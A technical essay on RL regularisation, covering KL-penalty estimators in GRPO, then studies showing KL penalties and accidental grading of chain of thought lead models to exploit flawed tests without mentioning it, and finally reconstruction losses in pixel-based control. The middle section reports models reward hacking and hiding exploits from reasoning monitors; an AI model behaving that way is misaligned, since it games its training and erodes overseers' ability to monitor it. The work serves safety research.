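In situations that the expert had never demonstrated, the network's standard deviation σ should have been large, but it fell almost to zero. The penalty then held the new policy to little more than a guess. Setting a minimum for σ would stop the gradient from exploding, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards bad actions. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With this as the reference, KL-regularised training significantly outperformed the best existing methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

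## How KL penalties are estimated and what training then optimises

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty assumes that training follows the gradient of the exact divergence. For whole answers from a language model, nobody can compute that divergence, because it is a sum over far too many possible answers. Developers can easily compute the probability that the policy and the reference model each give to a particular answer, so they sample answers from the policy and average some function of the two probabilities.

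Developers have to choose that function and where to put it in the training code. Some common choices penalise a different divergence from the one they intend, and one applies no penalty.

### K1 and K3

Let r be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability for it. The two most common estimators are

K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

The average of K1 over tokens sampled from the policy π is KL(π‖π_ref) by definition. The average of r is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so the r − 1 that K3 adds to K1 averages to zero and K3 has the same mean. The table shows both estimators for the two-token example from the start, where the divergence was 0.37 nats.

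| Token | Policy | Reference | r | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For a whole answer, developers add up the estimates for its tokens. K1 can be negative, unlike K3 and the true divergence. K3 is also less noisy when the two policies are close. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) tested both estimators on two bell curves of width 1. With means 0.1 apart, the standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true divergence for K1 and 1.42 times for K3. With means 1 apart, the figures were 2 and 1.7. In the two-token example, K3 is about as noisy as K1, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.66 respectively.

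### An accurate value with the wrong gradient

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average is the true divergence. Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and an unbiased estimate of a value need not have an unbiased gradient. The policy affects the average of an estimator K in two ways, because it determines both the value of K for each token and how often each token appears. The gradient therefore has two parts:

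∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K ∇ln π]

If developers add K to the loss, the software differentiates K for the sampled tokens but can't differentiate through the sampling, so the penalty contributes only E[∇K] to the expected gradient. If they subtract K from the reward instead, the software treats K as a fixed number, and the penalty contributes only E[K ∇ln π].

For K1 in the loss, the reference does not depend on the trained parameters, so ∇K1 = ∇ln π. Its average is

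Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

When K1 is used as a loss term, its expected gradient is zero whatever the reference policy is, so it adds noise but no penalty. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the full expected gradient of the KL penalty, because the only part left out is this zero term.

For K3 in the loss, ∇K3 = (1 − r)∇ln π. The 1 again contributes nothing on average, which leaves

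−Σ π (π_ref/π) ∇ln π = −Σ π_ref ∇ln π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the divergence with the two policies swapped. Most authors call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025) derive the same results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* but use the two names the other way round.

If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of token A, raising it slightly increases ln π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and decreases ln π(B) at a rate of 0.9. The next table gives the resulting average gradients, for which the correct value is 0.20, and the results Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models with each combination.

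| Estimator and placement | Gradient in the example | Unbiased gradient? | Training on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | 0.20 | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in loss | 0 | No | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in reward | −0.20 | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in loss | 0.40 | No | Stable |

The negative value for K3 in the reward means that the penalty pushes this policy further from the reference. K3 is large for token B because the policy chooses B less often than the reference does, but training then penalises choosing B, which makes it rarer still. With other probabilities, the penalty can push the policy towards the reference. Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20, which is the correct value.

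A biased estimator can also have the right gradient. Schulman's K2, which is ½(ln r)², averages 0.28 in the example instead of the true 0.37. But its derivative is K1 × ∇ln π, so K2 in the loss has the same expected gradient as K1 in the reward. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends either option.

### What GRPO's penalty optimises

GRPO adds a K3 term to the loss for each token. Liu and colleagues trace this choice to Schulman's description of K3 as unbiased. His post was about measuring a divergence, often as a diagnostic, and did not discuss gradients.

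Tang and Munos show that the entire penalty is a side effect of an optional term in the estimator. The expression −ln r + λ(r − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the divergence for any λ, and Schulman chose λ = 1 to reduce noise. When the expression is used in the loss, its expected gradient is λ times that of the forward KL. Setting λ to zero would therefore remove the penalty without changing the average value in the logs.

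The swapped divergence also has a different optimum. If each answer y is a single choice with reward R(y), the best policy under a forward KL penalty is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − R(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take the earlier example with three answers, in which the reference gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6. With β = 0.5, the intended optimum gives the wrong answer 17 per cent and the forward KL optimum gives it 24 per cent. With β = 0.1, the figures are 0.007 per cent and 5.8 per cent. A forward KL penalty makes it very costly to abandon anything the reference does often, even if it earns no reward.

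K3 in the loss only weakly discourages the policy from making a token more likely than the reference does. The coefficient on a token's gradient is 1 − r for K3 in the loss and −ln r for K1 in the reward, where r is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. If the policy has made a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, the coefficients are 0.99 for K3 and 4.6 for K1. If it has made the token 100 times less likely, they are −99 and −4.6. Liu and colleagues point out that K3's coefficient can never exceed 1 when a token becomes more likely, but has no limit when it becomes less likely. Developers who want a KL penalty to suppress behaviour that the reference almost never shows therefore get a weaker penalty from K3 in the loss than from K1 in the reward.

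In text, each token also affects the tokens that follow. Suppose the policy opens with a phrase that the reference would also use, but then continues with text that the reference would never write. The correct gradient discourages the opening because it weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, whereas a separate loss for each token penalises only the later text. Using K3 in the loss therefore does not exactly minimise the forward KL between whole answers either. It sums the forward KLs for single tokens, averaged over partial answers written by the policy, while the true forward KL averages over partial answers written by the reference.

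### Samples from an older policy

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify another fault in GRPO's penalty. GRPO makes several updates on each batch of answers, so after the first update the answers come from an older policy. GRPO corrects for this with an importance weight, w = π/π_old, in the reward part but not in the KL part. This weight reduces the influence of tokens that the current policy would produce less often than the older one.

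Multiplying K3 by w and differentiating the product fixes both faults for a single token. The derivative is w(K3 ∇ln π + ∇K3), which contains both parts of the gradient. This helps even on fresh samples, because w equals 1 there but its derivative is not zero. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same method under the name K3++.

The correction does not extend easily to whole answers. Shah and colleagues note that this would require multiplying the weights of all the tokens, and the product varies enormously for long answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on the AIME mathematics contests. They also changed the clipping rule and updated the reference policy during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the correct KL gradient alone.

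### Experiments with the four placements

Shah and colleagues first checked the algebra on a model small enough to calculate the gradient exactly. The model generates sequences of 0s and 1s, and the probability of a 1 depends on how many 1s have come before. They compared the exact gradient with estimates from 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each. Only using K1 in the reward gave a consistently small bias, and using K3 in the reward gave the largest.

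They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using fresh samples for every update and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With K1 in the loss, training was unstable at two of the four values for Qwen and at three for Llama, probably because of the noise, which grows with β. In theory these runs should match training without a penalty, and the stable ones did. Liu and colleagues also found K1 in the loss nearly indistinguishable from no penalty in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β value.

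Training was stable with both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, but K1 in the reward produced more accurate models. The table gives the average relative improvement in accuracy from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss. For example, a relative improvement of 6 per cent would raise accuracy from 50 to 53 per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
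| Qwen2.5-7B (β = 0.05) | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These comparisons hold β equal, but the strength of the penalty can still differ. In the two-token example, the penalty is twice as strong with K3 in the loss as with K1 in the reward. Larger values of β lowered accuracy for both, so some of the gap may come from the penalty's strength rather than its bias. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing runs at the same KL divergence. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, correct gradients and K3 in the loss gave similar rewards for a given divergence. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the reference.

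A further test by Shah and colleagues provides stronger evidence that the bias matters. They trained Qwen with β = 0.1 and put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. This beat K3 in the loss alone on every evaluation, even though K3 in the reward alone is disastrous. They could not explain why K3 in the loss gave lower accuracy than K1 in the reward by looking at how training changed the policy. K3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, as the derivation predicts, and left the policy with more entropy, but neither explains the lower accuracy.

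None of this shows that a KL penalty was worth having in these tasks. When Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no penalty.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where some machines keep generating answers while others update the policy, so the answers are always somewhat out of date. Shah and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model on Countdown at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one. Training was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss, and with K3 in the reward. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised it, and K1 in the reward again gave the more accurate model on MATH. All four gradients are biased in this setting, so an unbiased gradient can't explain that result. Regularly resetting the reference policy can also close the gap between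 training with and without a penalty, according to earlier work that Shah and colleagues cite.

### Does stable training make the bias harmless?

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, and many developers have trained good models this way. It restrains the policy because, for each token, it follows the gradient of the forward KL, which is smallest when the policy matches the reference. A developer might prefer the forward KL because it preserves more of what the reference does. Tang and Munos nevertheless call the usual implementation a bug, since its users generally meant to penalise the reverse KL.

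The stability also has limits. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and K3 in the loss made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied K3 to whole answers, found it unstable and switched to K2. K3 was unstable because r is the exponential of the difference in log-probability, which can be large for a whole answer. If the difference is 10, K3 can be about 22,000, while K2 is 50.

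DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, has since changed the penalty too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds the importance weight to K3. It reports that without the weight, updates become noisy and training unstable when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. The report presents this change with three other stability measures, so the finished model's performance doesn't show how much this one contributed. According to the report, a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

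I think the evidence supports using K1 in the reward by default. K3 in the loss works as a penalty for short runs that stay near the reference policy, but the previous section's formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply to it.

### What a logged KL value shows

On fresh samples from the same policy, all four combinations of K1 or K3 with reward or loss log the same KL value on average, so the logged KL can't be used to tell which objective training optimises. Someone who compared a run without a penalty to one with K1 in the loss would find little difference and might conclude that KL penalties don't matter. The same comparison with K3 in the reward would suggest that they ruin training. Both results would depend on how the penalty was implemented, so a study of "the effect of the KL penalty" needs to state the estimator and its placement, as well as β.

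The logged value can also be wrong if an earlier version of the policy produced the samples. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, K3 does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction unless the tokens come from the policy under evaluation. Suppose the policy in the two-token example gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when it produced the samples, but now gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.37 nats, but K1 would average 0.15 and K3 would average 0.59. Multiplying each sample by its importance weight corrects both averages to 0.37.

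## Penalties that separate written reasoning from behaviour

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking actions and answers alone. Developers usually apply a KL penalty to every token a language model produces, and many of a reasoning model's tokens are in its chain of thought. A penalty that changes the chain of thought can therefore weaken a safety check even if the model's answers stay the same.

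### Faithfulness and legibility

A June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* by Golechha, Black and Bloom, calls a chain of thought faithful if it matches what the model then does. The reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, the model exploits a flaw in a test without having mentioned the flaw, or writes about exploiting it and then does not. This definition is narrow because it compares the reasoning with the output and not with the computation inside the network, but a reader can apply it using only the text.

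Legibility, meaning whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, is separate from faithfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Such text can still accurately describe what the model is about to do. A model can also describe an honest attempt at a problem in fluent English and then submit a program that cheats. Developers use KL penalties partly to keep text legible, and a penalty might achieve this while making the reasoning less faithful.

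### How a penalty on every token affects the reasoning

Let c be the reasoning in a response and a the output that follows it. The divergence of the whole response from the reference policy is then the sum of two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π(c)‖π_ref(c)) + E[ KL(π(a|c)‖π_ref(a|c)) ]

The second part averages over reasoning written by the policy. In RLVR, the main reward usually depends only on a. The first part of the penalty therefore rewards the model for reasoning as the reference policy would, even though nobody intended to train the reasoning.

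This does not always make the reasoning unfaithful. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference policy's responses mention a flaw in the tests, and half of those exploit it. The other 99 per cent contain the usual reasoning, and only one in a thousand of those exploits the flaw. The table shows how far a policy that always exploited the flaw would diverge from this reference if its reasoning always mentioned the flaw, and if it never did.

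| Divergence in nats | Mentions the flaw | Reasons as usual |
|---|---|---|
| From the reasoning | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| From the output | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 6.9 |

Exploiting a flaw incurs a lower total KL penalty when the reasoning mentions it, because the reference policy rarely exploits a flaw it has not mentioned. The optimal policy under an exact KL penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio of probabilities between equally rewarded responses, so 83 per cent of its exploits would come with reasoning that mentions the flaw.

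GRPO's token-by-token penalty, however, does not penalise the reasoning for the unlikely output that follows it. Once the model exploits the flaw whether or not its reasoning mentions it, both kinds of reasoning get the same reward. The penalty on the reasoning is then lowest when the model mentions the flaw 1 per cent of the time, as the reference model does. The trained model therefore exploits the flaw nearly always and mentions it almost never.

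These probabilities are invented, and others would give a different result. If the reference policy exploited the flaw in 5 per cent of the responses where it reasoned as usual, even the exact penalty would leave about 91 per cent of exploits unmentioned. Whether a KL penalty harms faithfulness therefore depends on the reference policy's behaviour and on how developers implement the penalty.

### Training on tasks with flawed tests

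In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom first noticed the effect in March 2026 while training open models on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. The prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway. Passing the tests earned 4 points and putting the reasoning inside the expected tags earned 1, with nothing extra for exploiting a flaw.

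In the March experiments, Golechha and colleagues compared runs without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.02) for two sizes of Olmo, a family of open models. The penalised models were more likely to write about solving the problem properly and then submit a program that exploited a flaw, even though they had been prompted to make their reasoning match their output. With only two such comparisons, the researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

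The UK AISI researchers tested this more carefully in the June study. They selected problems that the model could solve honestly less than 2 per cent of the time, and changed only the KL penalty between runs. They ran Olmo-3-32b with three random seeds, and another language model consistently judged its reasoning less faithful with the penalty. They ran Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed, and about 70 per cent of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all of it with the penalty.

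The penalty made up only about 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss. A term this small can still determine whether the model mentions the flaw, because the test reward is the same either way.

The comparison is good evidence that the penalty reduced faithfulness in Olmo. The evidence for Qwen is weaker because it comes from one seed and the model was already mostly unfaithful. Two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already trained to reason, responded differently, learning to write two passages of reasoning in a row and describe the exploit in one of them.

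### Competing explanations

The UK AISI researchers think the most likely mechanism is suppression. The model could describe its exploit, but the reference policy rarely would, so the penalty makes the description less likely. The test reward doesn't offset this as long as the model can exploit the flaw without writing about it first. If the model needed written reasoning to find the flaw, responses containing that reasoning would earn more reward, which could outweigh the penalty.

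They consider three other explanations:

- **Habits from earlier training.** The starting model may strongly prefer to write about honest problem-solving. This could explain Qwen's high rate without a penalty, particularly if its developers had trained it on correct solutions to similar problems. It can't explain why Olmo reasoned faithfully without the penalty.
- **Memorisation.** The same three exploits worked on every problem, so a model could learn to use them without reasoning. The researchers reject this as the main cause because the unpenalised Olmo models had the same exploits available and still described them.
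- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work out the exploit in its internal activations, without needing the text. The researchers would expect such a model to misbehave more widely than one that had memorised the exploits, and their unfaithful models did not. They admit that the two are hard to tell apart.

However, memorisation and suppression could both be involved. Once a model had memorised an exploit, it could stop needing to write about it, and the penalty would then remove the writing. The faithful Olmo runs show that memorisable exploits alone don't cause the effect, but they don't show that the penalty would have had the same effect if the exploits had been harder to memorise.

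The researchers also found that divergence on reasoning tokens, relative to divergence on code, was much lower in unfaithful models than in faithful ones. This is weak evidence for suppression, because reasoning that describes an honest attempt resembles what the reference policy writes, so its divergence would be low whatever caused the model to write it.

Suppression matters in larger models only if they can exploit flaws without written reasoning. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini in several environments with known exploits, and the models could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning in text. This shows only that the models have this ability, since safety training usually stops them from using the exploits.

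The UK AISI researchers connect the result to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues predict unfaithful reasoning when text that scores well on the reasoning part can't describe the computation needed to score well on the output part. A KL penalty can create this conflict even if developers never explicitly reward or punish the reasoning. The UK AISI researchers therefore argue that a company that claims not to train on its models' reasoning should also disclose any such implicit rewards. Entropy terms on individual tokens are another example of an implicit reward, although it is less clear that they would push the reasoning in a particular direction.

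### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to drop the KL penalty, but then the reasoning may drift until people can no longer read it. The UK AISI researchers tried two alternatives on the same tasks. In one, they applied the penalty only to the output, not the reasoning, and the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half.

The improvement supports the suppression hypothesis, but the remaining half needs another explanation. One possibility is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training on one also changes the other. Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that researchers have observed this spillover from outputs to reasoning. Another possibility is that nothing in the reward favours faithful reasoning once the penalty on it is gone, so the reasoning can drift towards or away from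 faithfulness.

The other remedy rewarded faithfulness directly. A language model compared the reasoning with the output, and the researchers subtracted 0.5 points when the two did not match. Exploiting a flaw successfully still earned 4 points. Reasoning became almost entirely faithful, even with the KL penalty in place. The models kept exploiting the flaws, but they now wrote about doing so in their reasoning.

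That result is less certain than it seems because the same language model supplied the penalty and measured the outcome. A model that learned to satisfy this judge would score as faithful even if a more careful reader disagreed. The researchers raise this concern and say they do not know what else such training might change. Checking the reasoning with a judge not used in training would help show whether the result holds.

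### Faithful reasoning and misalignment

The UK AISI researchers also tested the trained models for misaligned behaviour unrelated to the programming problems, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. Models that had reasoned faithfully while learning to exploit flaws misbehaved about three times as often as those that had reasoned unfaithfully.

The proposed explanation is that a model that repeatedly writes about cheating learns to see itself as one that cheats, whereas a model that exploits flaws without writing about them learns a narrower habit. If so, a KL penalty could make reward hacking harder to detect but less likely to spread to other behaviour. The model with both a KL penalty and a faithfulness reward also had the higher rate of misalignment, which counts against the alternative explanation that the penalty reduces misalignment simply by keeping the model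 close to its starting point.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the difference. Golechha and colleagues warned in March that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't state its goals openly, so the tests may underestimate it in the unfaithful models. Their earlier results also don't show the same pattern in a smaller model. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo averaged a misalignment score of 4.0 per cent without the penalty and 4.3 per cent with it, although its reasoning was much less faithful with the penalty.

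### How far the results apply

All of these experiments used the same three flaws, which the prompt described to the model and which worked on every problem. Real training environments would probably contain more varied flaws, some of which would need written reasoning to exploit. However, the UK AISI researchers took the three flaws from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported that these flaws had occurred in Anthropic's own training environments.

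It is also unclear how many leading developers still use KL penalties. DeepSeek and Kimi have published training methods that include one or an equivalent, but the DAPO paper recommends leaving it out, and companies with private methods rarely say whether they use one. The researchers think the effect could occur in commercial training but say its likelihood is hard to estimate.

### Accidental penalties on reasoning

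*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more direct case, a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. It also reports that, during training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

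Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to about 80, a drop of only about 10 per cent. Anyone who judged the training by the frequency of suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

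Google also examined a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the fall, although it is only one comparison. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI accidentally let the models that graded responses see the reasoning as well, during part of the training of models that included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller releases. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported that it found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the affected models, but that it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, in 8 per cent of training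 episodes for three of its models.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but described how it could have missed a serious effect. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. Suppose 0.1 per cent of those, or about 15 in every million responses overall, mentioned harmful goals, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Commercial training runs are so large that even 15 responses in a million might be more training than most published experiments on the subject have used.

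The findings from Google and OpenAI may be compatible. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which the model often discussed in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning. The amount of pressure on the reasoning probably matters more than whether a grader could see it.

### A reward for readable reasoning

Some developers train the reasoning deliberately. To stop the model mixing languages, *DeepSeek-R1* added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The developers kept the reward because people preferred the more readable text.

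This reward should interfere less with faithfulness than a KL penalty on the same text. A model can describe an exploit as easily in English as in a mixture of English and Chinese, so the reward doesn't encourage it to omit the description. The reward also can't correct a false account. A conflict would arise if mixing languages helped the model reason. The small loss of performance is consistent with that, but it could also come from the extra demand on training.

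A KL penalty discourages unusual content as well as unusual language, because it measures only how likely the reference policy was to write each token. Developers who want the penalty mainly for readability could remove it from the reasoning and use a narrower reward for consistent language instead. The UK AISI study did not test this combination, and its experiment with the penalty on the output alone suggests that some unfaithful reasoning would remain.

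## Reconstruction losses and what a representation keeps

An agent that learns from images must learn which parts of an image matter as well as what to do. When reward is too sparse for it to learn either, developers often add a reconstruction loss, which provides a training signal on every frame. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the agent's representation, and the loss penalises the squared error of each pixel.

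The term also guards against representation collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly every image the same code, because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from identical codes. But unlike a sparse autoencoder, which is trained mainly to reconstruct its input, the agent does not need the rebuilt image. The loss makes the encoder keep whatever helps rebuild the image, whether or not it helps the agent act.

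### Other auxiliary tasks

Reconstruction is one of several tasks developers use to train a representation. The alternatives differ in what the network must predict, and each has its own weakness.

| Auxiliary task | What the network predicts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Every pixel of the image | Large areas count most, even if they are irrelevant |
| Reward prediction | The next reward | Gives no information while reward is always zero |
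| Latent prediction | Its own code for the next image | A constant code is perfectly predictable |
| Contrastive learning | Which codes belong to the same or successive images | Irrelevant details also help to tell images apart |

*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) reports two of these weaknesses in simulated robots. When the researchers trained an agent on latent prediction without reward prediction, its representation collapsed. Reward prediction can also discard information the agent needs. A walking robot's reward may depend only on the movement of its centre of mass, but choosing the next action requires the angle and speed of every joint. Scores fell significantly when the researchers attached a simple linear reward predictor directly to the representation, and they attribute the drop to this kind of missing information.

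### A code with room for one number

A small example shows how reconstruction can make a representation lose useful information. Suppose an image contains a background with a variance of 9 and, independently, a target whose position has a variance of 1. The reward depends only on the target, and the representation can hold only one number. The main loss is the squared error in predicting the target's position, and the auxiliary loss, with coefficient λ, is the squared error in reconstructing both the background and the target's position.

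If the code keeps the target, the main loss is zero and the reconstruction error is 9, for a total of 9λ. If it keeps the background, the main loss is 1 and the reconstruction error is 1, for a total of 1 + λ. Keeping the background gives the lower total when λ is above 1/8.

Mixing the background and the target in the code does not help. If a share s of the code's variance comes from the background and the rest from the target, the total loss under the best linear predictions is s(1 + λ) + (1 − s)9λ. This is linear in s, so the minimum is at s = 0 or s = 1, except when λ = 0.125, where every mixture is equally good. The best code therefore switches abruptly from the target to the background as λ rises past 0.125.

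The same reasoning applies to more features. Suppose they are independent, and dropping feature i adds uᵢ to the main loss and its variance vᵢ to the reconstruction error. A code with room for k features should keep those with the largest values of uᵢ + λvᵢ. As λ grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by variance alone. In an image, variance adds up over pixels, so a feature's size also affects its ranking. A ball of 25 pixels covers only about 0.4 per cent of an 84 × 84 image.

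Developers add reconstruction because reward is sparse, but sparse reward also lowers the λ at which the code switches from the target to the background. If the reward depends on the target in only one frame in 100, dropping the target adds an average of 0.01 to the main loss instead of 1, and the code switches at λ = 0.00125.

More capacity removes the problem. A code with room for two numbers can keep both features, so both losses fall to zero whatever the value of λ. Gradient conflict could still slow training.

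### Bisimulation and distracting backgrounds

One way to decide what to keep is to ask which differences between states affect future reward. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each group of bisimilar states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this idea into a training loss called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It compares pairs of images and trains the encoder so that the distance between their codes matches

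|rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ × (distance between the predicted next codes)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two rewards. If two images show a robot in the same pose in front of different videos, the same actions will earn the same rewards now and at every later step. The only consistent distance between their codes is then zero, so the encoder should learn to ignore the video.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, with 10 random seeds. They ran the tasks with the usual plain background, with moving coloured circles, and with natural videos. SLAC, a reconstruction method, generally did best on plain backgrounds. With natural videos, DBC did substantially better than both SLAC and DBC's own architecture trained with a reconstruction loss.

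They also trained agents to drive along a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, using images from five cameras. DBC drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for SAC without any auxiliary loss and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and latent states. The agent with a reconstruction loss did poorly. It did worse than SAC alone, which suggests that the reconstruction loss did harm here, although the comparison used only three seeds.

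These results are better evidence against reconstruction than for DBC's particular loss. When Tomar and colleagues trained SAC with just reward prediction and latent prediction on six tasks with driving videos in the background, it outperformed the published DBC scores. On a harder benchmark in 2026, DBC averaged 68 points out of a possible 1,000, while a leading reconstruction method averaged 277.

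Bisimulation also does poorly on the problem that reconstruction was originally added to solve. Until an agent has found some reward, every state it has seen looks bisimilar to every other, so the ideal DBC code is a constant.

### Rebuilding only the relevant part

Tomar and colleagues also tested whether the problem was reconstruction itself or reconstructing the wrong things. Adding full pixel reconstruction to their simple agent lowered its scores when videos played in the background. Dreamer learns a model of its environment partly by reconstruction and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. It did well on plain backgrounds but failed on some tasks with videos.

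They then had the decoder draw only the robot on a black background. This was enough for robust performance in a sparse-reward task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. In the example above, the same change would remove the background's variance from the reconstruction error, so keeping the background would no longer reduce that error.

However, the decoder needs information about which pixels matter, which a simulator can supply but a camera on a real robot cannot. TIA, which is designed to learn the separation between relevant and irrelevant pixels, improved only moderately on Dreamer in these tests. Even with the correct pixels, the agent failed on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target.

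### Images and vectors

*Reinforcement Learning with Automated Auxiliary Loss Search* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good auxiliary losses. The algorithm repeatedly trained agents with 100 candidate losses, kept the best quarter and altered them to produce the next 100. The researchers then compared the average scores of losses that included state reconstruction with those of losses that did not.

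| Task | From images | From vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Run | +42 | −50 |
| Reacher-Easy | +71 | – |
| Walker-Walk | +14 (not significant) | – |
| Hopper-Hop | – | −26 |
| Quadruped-Run | – | −82 |

A vector here is a list of measurements such as joint positions and speeds. Such a list is already compact and mostly relevant, so an auxiliary loss has less to improve. But the network in this experiment had to predict the code that a slowly updated copy of its encoder gave to the same state, not reconstruct pixels. The researchers suggest that the loss helped on images because they also cropped the images at random, which they did not do with vectors. The comparison between losses with and without reconstruction is also only a correlation, since those losses differed in other ways, and the search trained each candidate with a single seed.

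### World models in 2026

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. Its method, VIBES, keeps most of Dreamer but replaces reconstruction with two requirements. The encoder's code must predict the reward, and it must predict the next code as accurately as a second network that receives the whole history of images and actions. If the encoder drops something that affects later codes, the second network can still use it to predict better, so training pushes the encoder to keep it.

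Neither requirement penalises the encoder for keeping the background. Freed and colleagues instead add a fixed amount of noise to the code, which limits how much information it can carry, and rely on the objective to determine which information that is. They also trained the same architecture with a reconstruction loss. The table gives average scores over five seeds on the Distracting Control Suite, which varies the background video, the robot's colour and the camera angle. None of the test videos appeared in training.

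| Task | VIBES | Same architecture with reconstruction | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 844 | 144 | 103 |
| Cartpole | 696 | 543 | 339 |
| Cheetah | 489 | 469 | 309 |
| Finger | 670 | 347 | 33 |
| Reacher | 930 | 360 | 332 |
| Walker | 574 | 639 | 547 |
| Average | 701 | 417 | 277 |

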